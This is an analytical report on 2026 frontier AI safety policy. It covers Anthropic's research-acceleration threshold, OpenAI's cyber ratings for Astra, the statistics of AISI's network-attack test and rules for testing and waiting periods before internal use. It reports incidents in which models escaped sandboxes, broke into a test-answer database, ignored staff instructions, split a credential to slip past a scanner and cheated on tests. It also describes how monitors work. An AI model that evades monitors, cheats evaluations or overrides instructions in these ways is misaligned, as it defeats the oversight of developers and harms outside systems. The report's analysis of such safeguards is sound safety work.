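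| 3.4, July 2026 | no crossing if AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes |

Under version 3.4, a developer can cross the threshold in two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities could double, compared both with the rate expected without significant AI help and with the fastest extended rate seen without it, over at least three generations of models. For the second way, it must also be plausible that automating research explains much of the doubling and that the trend would lead to further acceleration. Anthropic can act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. It concedes that the threshold has proven hard to turn into something measurable.

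METR's October estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic falls just short of the threshold, but its interval extends to both sides, so the estimate can't establish whether the threshold was crossed. Even a perfect measurement of speed wouldn't have shown that progress will keep accelerating, because the speed-up could be a single jump, which critics argue would fit the data just as well.

A simple calculation shows how long a doubling takes to become visible. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year and suddenly starts to rise by 30. Each model's score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is roughly what Epoch AI's interval for o3-pro implies. Someone who compares one model from the start of a period of t years with one from the end can measure the yearly rate to within

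1.96 · √2 · 1.6 / t ≈ 4.4 / t points

This is a 95% margin, and it assumes that the old rate is known exactly.

| Time at the doubled rate | Progress made, at the old pace | Range for the measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 0.8 to 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 1 year | 1.4 to 2.6 times |
| 12 months | 2 years | 1.7 to 2.3 times |

After three months, the measurement can't distinguish a doubling in the rate of progress from no change. After six months it can, but by then the developer has made a year's worth of progress at the old rate. Scores for more models would narrow the range, and errors that affect all models equally would partly cancel out, but the cause of the speed-up would still be uncertain.

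OpenAI sets a higher threshold for AI self-improvement. Its 2025 framework places the Critical level at either a superhuman AI research scientist or a fivefold acceleration in developing each new generation of models, sustained for several months. Critics object that a fivefold acceleration could also lie within measurement error, because estimates of how quickly algorithms improve are uncertain by a factor of about three. This objection seems too strong if a developer uses the same measure before and after the acceleration. In the example above, a developer would measure a fivefold rate after three months as a speed-up of between 3.8 and 6.2 times, which is clearly faster than ordinary progress.

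A better objection is that OpenAI doesn't define a generation or say how many months are "several", so two people with the same data could reach different verdicts. The threshold also comes late, since six months at five times the old speed amount to two and a half years of progress before the developer has to act. A higher threshold is easier to detect because more progress has to happen before it is crossed, but that also makes it less useful as a warning.

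The critics would replace it with a concrete rule that development should stop when an independent body determines that METR's 50% time horizon has reached two months. This would be much clearer, but METR couldn't currently tell when a model had reached that threshold. METR counts two months of work as about 334 hours, some 21 times the length at which it considers its measurements unreliable. Giving the decision to an independent body is the stronger part of the proposal, because it would help with any threshold, including one that requires judgement.

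In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. It also reported that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, had criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. The context suggests that the activated part concerns the research threshold. But as with Opus 4, activating a safeguard wouldn't by itself mean that Anthropic considers a threshold crossed.

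### Graded judgement and fixed lines

The evidence on Opus 4 is a good argument for graded assessment. Seven tests gave partly conflicting results, the most important result had a margin of error larger than its distance from the threshold, and one cut-off was impossible to reach. A rule that based the decision on any single score would have been arbitrary. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2025, it had already observed that capability thresholds don't naturally group into discrete levels. Risk also depends on factors that capability tests don't measure, such as how well the safeguards work and what other companies have already released.

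Fixed thresholds are meant to bind a company before it knows how hard its promise will be to keep. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy makes its original promise to pause conditional. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It now promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one beyond the research threshold, only in certain situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the promise then holds only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection.

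Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it applies in the very situations where a commitment would matter most. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He says the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. A flexible policy can change in response to unforeseen evidence or to commercial pressure, and outsiders may not be able to tell which caused a given change.

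Fixed thresholds also make it easier to hold a company accountable. Anyone can see that 2.53 is below 2.8 and ask why Anthropic added safeguards, and could ask why it hadn't if the score were 3.1. Few people can check whether "somewhat unlikely" was the right phrase, especially if the company has redacted the evidence. Version 3.0 requires outside review when a report covers highly capable models and redacts important information. This protection is useful but depends on the company first recognising that its model is highly capable. Vague standards are also harder to enforce as law, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that laws including New York's RAISE Act built on policies of this kind.

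The research threshold had five wordings in 21 months, which illustrates the danger of gradual loosening, although it isn't clear that the threshold was loosened overall. Most of the changes have defensible reasons. Version 3.1, for instance, excluded a doubling of researchers' productivity because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. But that clarification and the one in July both ruled out readings under which Anthropic would have crossed the threshold sooner. A company that keeps redefining a threshold as its models approach it should at least publish how the new model would have fared under the old wording.

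The break-even calculation suggests combining fixed lines with graded assessments. A fixed line set early can automatically trigger responses that cause little disruption, such as further tests, an outside review or stricter classifiers, and it doesn't matter much if that line is somewhat arbitrary. A single noisy score is a poor basis for a long pause, so that decision justifies the work of a graded assessment. The assessment will persuade more people if someone other than the developer makes it.

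On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to the company's next frontier model, although no threshold had required one. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company moved the start of pre-training from November to January and raised the safety and security standards it must meet first. Amodei said no incident had prompted the changes. He also called for a law under which government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable.

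## Cyber capability: OpenAI's High and Critical levels and the UK institute's network test

OpenAI rates its own models' ability to carry out cyberattacks against fixed levels, and in 2026 its rating rose from High to Critical in seven months. During that time the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had several companies' models attack a simulated company network and counted how far they got. OpenAI's record of this growth is a few ratings and AISI's is a set of counts, but the jumps in both are weak evidence of when the models improved.

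### What High and Critical mean

A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-protected) targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity (flaws a program's makers don't yet know about) in many hardened critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

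OpenAI's High and Critical levels both describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold depends on how much expected harm a model adds. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore be High for OpenAI and still below Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy left the level undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

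### From High in February to Critical in September

The scores of OpenAI's models rose for months before the first verdict. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a test system and find a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced in December that it would plan and test as though each new model could reach High.

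| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's verdict | What it set in motion |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, as a precaution | safeguards before release |
| 7 August | "cannot rule out" Critical for Astra | stricter isolation, stronger protection of the weights, monitoring of all agents running on Astra |
| 1 September | Astra meets Critical | safeguards during development as well as before release |
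| 3 September | Astra released | strongest cyber functions held back for a small group of testers |

The February verdict is poor evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was a turning point, because OpenAI had already decided to assume that its next models might be High. OpenAI gave the same verdict to GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 Sol in June. On AISI's network, GPT-5.3-Codex completed about 11 of 32 steps on average and GPT-5.5 about 22, so the number of steps completed roughly doubled while the verdict stayed the same.

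OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the August verdict the day after the company reached it, along with a pause in Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated detectors check every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computation OpenAI uses to run the monitored models.

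Twenty-five days later, OpenAI moved from saying it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold to concluding that it had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes this to more evidence and further tests, so the new verdict mostly reflects a change in what the company knew, not in what Astra could do. It also made less difference than it might seem, because many of the internal safeguards had started with the earlier verdict. Allowing safeguards to start before a capability is confirmed is an advantage of the "cannot rule out" standard, which Anthropic had applied to Claude Opus 4.

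On the same day, OpenAI announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

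### Was Astra's jump real?

OpenAI couldn't use its old tests for High to answer this, because it had retired them after recent models saturated them. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that asks models to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated, because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling another.

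The results on newer material are more convincing. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets in an internal test made up almost entirely of undisclosed flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra scored 86 out of 226 on challenges that use real systems, while Sol scored 34. These gaps are too large to put down to chance, but they don't show whether the gain came suddenly or built up between the two releases.

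It is harder to say whether the jump reached Critical. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a build of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's hardest group.

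"Many" and "hardened" are matters of degree, so testers could accept all of these results and still disagree about the verdict. The published evidence is stronger for a large improvement over Sol than for success against many hardened systems. Erring on the side of caution was still reasonable, as it was with Opus 4.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's test network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence to take it over fully. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Success therefore shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks, which is some way short of OpenAI's Critical level.

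Models work on the network until they finish or use 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first completions, in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint of the same model. The table's last column shows the true success rates compatible with each count.

| Model | Average steps | Completions | 95% exact interval |
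|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | not given | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, May report | not given | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

GPT-5.5 appears twice because AISI's first report gave one fewer completion than the May post. The first report's count comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

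### What ten attempts can show

The intervals use a method called Clopper–Pearson. For a model with k successes in n attempts, the lower end is the true rate at which k or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. With no successes, the upper end has a simple formula:

upper end = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

Opus 4.6 failed to complete the network in all ten attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as 31%. Anterola and colleagues list the rate as below 5%, which would take 72 failures in a row to support at the same confidence level.

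The first completion is only weak evidence of a clear break between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If the two models had been equally good and had managed three completions between them, all three would have gone to the same model 21% of the time. The evidence for a difference between the two Mythos checkpoints is weaker still, because equally good checkpoints with nine completions between them would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. AISI has other evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer checkpoint completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. Together, the results make it plausible that, as AISI argues, a later version of the same model can change estimates of what the best AI can do, even without a new release.

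The date of a first completion is a poor marker of when models gained the ability, because it also depends on how many attempts testers make. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 23% chance of at least one completion in five attempts, 40% in ten and 92% in fifty. If AISI had run every model fifty times, the first completion might have come from an earlier model.

Anterola and colleagues also cite gains of up to 59% when the token limit rises from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. They count 15 attempts with Opus 4.5, but most stopped at 10 million tokens and only five had the full 100 million. AISI has also found cheating in all its cyber capability tests, according to its summary of a July post. Testers therefore have to check how a model reached the end before they count an attempt as a success.

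### Counting steps instead of completions

The average number of steps rose more smoothly, by 5 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and by 6 from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The second gain came in a shorter time, so progress may have sped up, but the averages show no jump like the change from never finishing to finishing three times in ten.

Both can be true for the same reason as with exact-match scores, with steps in place of tokens. If each step has the same chance q of success and a failure ends the attempt, then

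completion rate = q³²

average steps = q · (1 − q³²) / (1 − q)

A model that averages 11 steps would complete the test about 8% of the time, one that averages 16 steps about 22%, and one that averages 22 steps about 46%.

The real completion rates were probably lower than this, because some steps are much harder than others and models get stuck at the same places. The Mythos results suggest as much. Three completed attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in the ten attempts, so the other seven averaged about 18, not far above the Opus 4.6 average of 16. Much of the difference between the two models' averages therefore comes from the three completed attempts. Anterola and colleagues' table makes this hard to see because it pairs the earlier checkpoint's average of 22 steps with the newer one's 6 completions. If both figures came from the same ten attempts, the four failures would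 have averaged only 7 steps.

Step counts aren't precise either. If single attempts typically varied by 6 steps around their average, the difference between two ten-attempt averages would have a 95% margin of error of about 5 steps, so a gain of 6 would barely exceed it. The count also depends on how the designers divided up the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores progress by those. This measure depends less on the exact division, but it is coarser.

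Completions remain the better guide to immediate danger, but steps give earlier warning of it. Steps are also the only way to compare models that never finish. AISI used them in July to assess models whose weights anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. All three would have scored zero on completions. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than its larger set of short tasks because it uses only a few networks, and adds that a stalled attempt doesn't show whether the model lacked a particular skill or couldn't keep a long plan going.

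The earlier Mythos checkpoint never completed Cooling Tower, which is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its score of zero is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

### AISI's trend and its six long tasks

AISI also uses its shorter tasks to estimate models' cyber time horizons, meaning the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is growth by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

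The February figure doesn't depend much on which models are included, since leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The results for the newest models are much less certain. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Even if the six were a random sample of long tasks, a perfect record would still be compatible with a success rate as low as 54% on such tasks. AISI therefore can't tell how far above the old trend Mythos Preview is, much as METR couldn't measure reliably above 16 hours.

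AISI could calculate these horizons only because it limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task; without the limit, they succeed too often. The limit keeps the results comparable over time but understates what the models can do, probably by a growing amount, because recent models benefit most from a larger budget. AISI could therefore underestimate how fast the horizons are growing even if every measurement is correct.

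### Floors based on a lower confidence bound

In April 2026, OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.5 led to safeguards and a programme of restricted access for trusted users. Mythos Preview did at least as well on AISI's network test, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to trigger. Anterola and colleagues use this case to argue for minimum thresholds that apply to every company.

They propose several floors instead of one. The lowest is the ability to complete AISI's network at all, the next is the ability to find and exploit flaws in real software without help, and the highest is the ability to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. A company whose model crosses the lowest floor would have to strengthen its safeguards. The number of attempts, the token limit and the harness would be fixed in advance, which deals with several of the problems above.

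Anterola and colleagues want the lowest floor not to depend on one lucky attempt, but under their rule one is enough to cross it. A model crosses the floor when the lower end of its Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero, which happens whenever it has at least one success. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of 0.25%, and one in a thousand still gives more than zero.

An easy fix is to require the interval's lower end to exceed a positive rate, such as 5%. A model would then need at least 3 successes in 10 attempts, or 7 in 50. The table compares how often a model would cross the floor under each rule.

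| True completion rate | Any success in 10 | Any success in 50 | Lower end above 5%, 10 attempts | Lower end above 5%, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | 7% | 23% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99% | 32% | 90% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99% | 62% | over 99% |

The original rule reliably flags capable models, but it also flags many that almost never succeed. The repaired rule needs more than ten attempts, because with ten it would miss two-thirds of models that complete the network 20% of the time. GPT-5.5 would have been below the floor on AISI's first count and above it on the second.

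More attempts would be affordable. AISI reports that a full attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so fifty would cost about $4,250 in model use. Newer models may cost more, and staff have to review the results, but the total is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Anterola and colleagues prefer zero as the cutoff because any other number would be open to dispute. They also argue that the first completions came at the points where OpenAI and AISI independently saw a meaningful threshold. The second argument doesn't fit OpenAI's record, because the company had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, when no model had completed the network.

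More fundamentally, a lower bound puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous. A "cannot rule out" rule would use the upper bound and require safeguards unless a company can show that the true rate is below, say, 5%. Opus 4.6, with no completions in ten attempts, wouldn't pass; it would need 72 failures in a row. Under the lower-bound rule, fewer attempts make it easier for a model to stay below the floor, so someone other than the company should set the number of attempts.

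For the second floor, Anterola and colleagues suggest CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws. The best models succeed about 20% of the time. With that many tasks, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so a rule based on a lower bound would work well. They would track this ability separately because cyber skills don't all improve together. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning flaws into working attacks, by one outside estimate, but less clearly ahead at finding them.

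The highest floor comes closest to OpenAI's Critical level, and AISI can't test it on its present networks because nobody defends them. AISI has said it will build networks with active monitoring and a response to intrusions. Its list of posts up to late October 2026 includes none announcing a completion count for Astra, even on the undefended network. Most models may well fail every attempt on defended networks at first, and the number of steps they complete would then be the only sign of how close they are to succeeding.

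## Which checkpoint was tested: internal use, staged review and waiting periods

A floor of this kind applies to the tested snapshot, and the developer usually has others. AISI's newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, for example, did better than an earlier one with the same name. While outsiders test one version of a model, the developer may be training it further, and staff may already be using a later one. Several incidents at OpenAI in 2026 drew attention to the period before release, and by the end of November both OpenAI and Anthropic had new rules for it.

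### The tested version and the released one

Outside testers typically get a model a few weeks before the public does. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists several cases. Google gave outside groups a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks, but they could only send it prompts and read the answers. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, and spent three weeks testing it, apparently the longest documented access to any recent model. Under the EU code of practice, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most tests of severe risks.

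General ability doesn't change much in four weeks. If a company's models improve by 15 index points a year, they gain about 1.2 points in that time, and at the 29 points a year that METR estimated for Anthropic, they gain 2.2. Behaviour can change much faster. Some of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned became misaligned within about 40 training steps. A result about ability is therefore more likely to still hold for the released version than a result about behaviour. Anthropic relied on a result about ability when it cleared Sonnet 4 partly on an earlier version's uplift trial, but a similar claim about a model's honesty would need new tests.

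Testers also choose a different version on purpose. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that they often use "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public model's guardrails. These variants are better for measuring ability because a refusal hides what a model can do. But testing them doesn't show how well the guardrails work, so a developer has to test the released version too.

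Testing a model without guardrails is also risky. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without guardrails. The models cheated by escaping from the isolated test environment and breaking into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data, including the answers to the test.

### Failures that appeared only in use

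A day before it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI reported problems with an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring and saw failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed.

In one case, staff told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment it ran in), found one and posted the results publicly. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised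 pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole credential.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session instead of single actions. To test the new safeguards, it replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop, which did no damage because it timed out. The replay is a limited test because the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier actions.

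The model had been trained further by the time staff got it back, so any test from before the pause was run on different weights. The public can have the same problem with released models. ChatGPT's router chose among several versions of GPT-5 under one name, and Fable and Mythos are the same model. Someone reading an evaluation can't tell from the name whether it covers the model they are using. Developers could solve this by publishing an exact identifier for each version they test or serve, along with the safeguards applied to it.

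OpenAI concluded from the episode that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should combine tests with limited, monitored use. The argument is persuasive for failures that take hours of real work to appear. But it also means staff were the first to encounter those failures, on systems connected to the outside world.

### Safety reviews before training continues

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that testing just before release comes too late for some risks. A company's own use of a model can be dangerous, and somebody could steal the stored weights. Delaying public release doesn't address either problem, so *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against relying on such delays unless the developer also delays development and internal use.

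OpenAI began to slow down the earlier stages in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while using smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. Starting with smaller runs is sensible, but they produce different models from the largest run, and some changes in behaviour appear only in larger models.

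A model still in training caused another incident on 20 September. It exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's account of the incident, adds that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A rule about release or internal deployment wouldn't have applied to this model, because it was still being trained.

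Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

That definition fits a finished system better than one in training. A safety case for a training run has to cover models that don't exist yet, because each training step changes the weights. Evidence from the latest checkpoint supports the case only if the developer can also argue that the next stretch of training won't change the model too much, or that the safeguards would hold if it did. OpenAI concedes that it is difficult to make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new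 abilities bring new complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the initial guidelines in more detail. Developers should:

- remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that try to exploit the environment
- track whether models recognise that someone is testing them, and set levels at which this blocks further progress
- keep a model's written reasoning hidden from automated graders, so that it doesn't learn to evade monitoring
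- use checkpoints from the current run to attack the sandbox and find its weaknesses
- keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter, and pause the run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alarm.

Using checkpoints to attack the sandbox is a good response to the snapshot problem, because the test becomes harder as the model improves. However, it tests the sandbox only against the current model, not the one that will exist after more training. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer needs other rules for internal and external use.

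In its post of 18 November, OpenAI described how its protections change as a model passes safety reviews and moves from research to internal and then external use. At the research stage, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it trains the model without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. IT之家 reports that staff can cut off further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop command. Once a model is cleared for internal use, employees can give it access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems. The company then relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring.

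OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. If OpenAI trains the model further before releasing it, the test results behind that decision won't describe the version people get, and OpenAI will have to rerun some of the tests.

The reviews leave the final decision with the developer. OpenAI may take a decision to its Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees the process. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposed more independent review for a hypothetical government-run AI project. Each new stage of development would need a safety case, and a board of technical experts would have the legal authority to refuse permission.

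On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to review some of the evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms, which let the assessors receive checkpoints, training data and monitoring records as their work requires. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. Among other claims, it will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers and whether any model tried to do so during internal use.

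Access to checkpoints could show when a behaviour began, which tests of a finished model can't. But Apollo will get only selected checkpoints, and as with the Pythia models, which ones are chosen can determine whether a change is visible. OpenAI can also ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The post welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

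### Proposals for a waiting period

A waiting period would keep staff from using a new model until a fixed time has passed. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, had suggested that companies do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. Anna Wang made a more detailed proposal on 11 November in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026).

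Under her rule, a developer first files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short string calculated from the exact weights, so changing even one weight almost certainly produces a different hash. For the next X days, the developer can use the checkpoint internally only for safety testing, though it can keep training the model. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint for a specific purpose, such as countering a model that is already causing damage.

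On 30 November Amodei announced a shorter and narrower waiting period at Anthropic, and proposed a longer one that would be required by law for all frontier developers. According to the Straits Times article *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the aim is to stop AI systems from improving their successors so fast that the process runs out of control.

| | Anna Wang's proposal | Anthropic's experiment | Amodei's proposed law |
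|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | 14 days, possibly longer later | 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend it |
| Start | filing of the hash | end of training | end of training |
| Models covered | families with a checkpoint substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait | each model that advances the frontier | frontier models with significantly greater capabilities |
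| What must wait | all internal use except safety testing | research to make future models more capable | use of the model to make future frontier models more capable |

### Which checkpoint starts the clock

Suppose a developer needs 60 days of post-training to turn a base model into a finished one, and the law requires a 60-day wait. If the wait starts at the first checkpoint, it ends when training does and adds no delay, but testers will have spent most of it on versions that differ from the finished model. If the wait starts at the final checkpoint, they can test the finished model for all 60 days, but any late correction creates a new final checkpoint and another 60-day wait.

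Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's waiting period as the first 14 days after training. This wording leaves unclear whether staff may use a checkpoint during training, and whether further fine-tuning would start another wait. Anthropic would need to settle both points before anyone could check whether it was keeping the rule.

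Anna Wang's main version avoids the problem by giving each checkpoint its own waiting period of X days. If a developer files a new checkpoint every s days, the newest one its staff can use is always between X and X + s days old. With a 14-day wait and a new checkpoint every 10 days, it is 14 to 24 days old. The waiting period is then a steady lag, and a developer that wants its staff to have recent models has a reason to file checkpoints often.

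This version of the rule has a drawback when the model already in use has a flaw. OpenAI trained its long-horizon model further to make it safer. If staff were already using the old model, a strict rule would keep the safer one from them for X days. The emergency exception might not help, because it covers only specific incidents. The developer could instead suspend the flawed model, as OpenAI did.

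### How similar is similar enough?

Anna Wang also considers starting the waiting period with any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the one the developer finally deploys. This would allow small corrections without a new wait. However, a hash can't show whether two checkpoints are similar, only whether they are identical.

A small amount of fine-tuning can greatly change what a model does, so limiting further training wouldn't be enough on its own. Comparing test scores is better but needs many attempts. On AISI's network, ten attempts with each of two Mythos checkpoints were too few to be sure which was better. A workable rule would probably allow only limited further training and require the most important tests to be repeated on the final checkpoint. The full waiting period would restart if the results got worse or the tests were too imprecise to tell.

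A hash also covers only the weights. After the waiting period, a developer could give the same checkpoint a better harness, more computation or access to more of the developer's systems. On ARC-AGI-3, a different harness raised an unchanged model's score by 37 points. The registration should therefore include the tools and permissions the developer tested, and the developer should run new tests before expanding them.

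Deciding which models have to wait raises the "frog-boiling" problem again, because each model may be only slightly better than its predecessor. Anna Wang has a good answer, which is to compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait. Suppose a gain of 3 points counts as significant and, after one model completes its wait, the company produces four more, each 2 points better than the one before. The second and fourth would have to wait.

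### The incentive to save fewer checkpoints

A stricter rule would also pause training until each checkpoint had completed its wait. Suppose a run needs 100 days of computing and each wait lasts 10 days. The run would take 190 days with nine intermediate checkpoints and 110 days with one. The developer would have a strong reason to register as few checkpoints as possible, and testers would then see less of what happened during training.

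Anna Wang rejects this version partly for that reason. She also expects that researchers would keep finding better methods while training was paused, so the next run could bring a larger jump. Her own version covers a model family as soon as one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable. This still gives developers some reason not to look closely, because a developer that doesn't test its checkpoints may not notice that the rule applies. She proposes penalizing developers who wrongly claim that a model isn't covered. Requiring tests at fixed intervals would also help, because developers couldn't then avoid the rule by postponing their tests.

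### The exemption for safety work

During Anthropic's 14 days, staff can still use the new model for work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capability. The line between them is often unclear. For example, OpenAI trained its model to remember instructions during long tasks as a safety measure, but this also makes a model more useful.

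The exemption exists for a good reason, since a more capable model may be better at finding security holes or checking another model's behaviour. But it doesn't protect a company against a misaligned model. Transformer points out that such a model could quietly falsify results or steer researchers in the wrong direction. Sabotaging safety research would be especially damaging, because the company uses that research to decide whether the next model is safe. Anna Wang's narrower exemption, which lets staff test the new model but not use it for other work, deals better with this risk.

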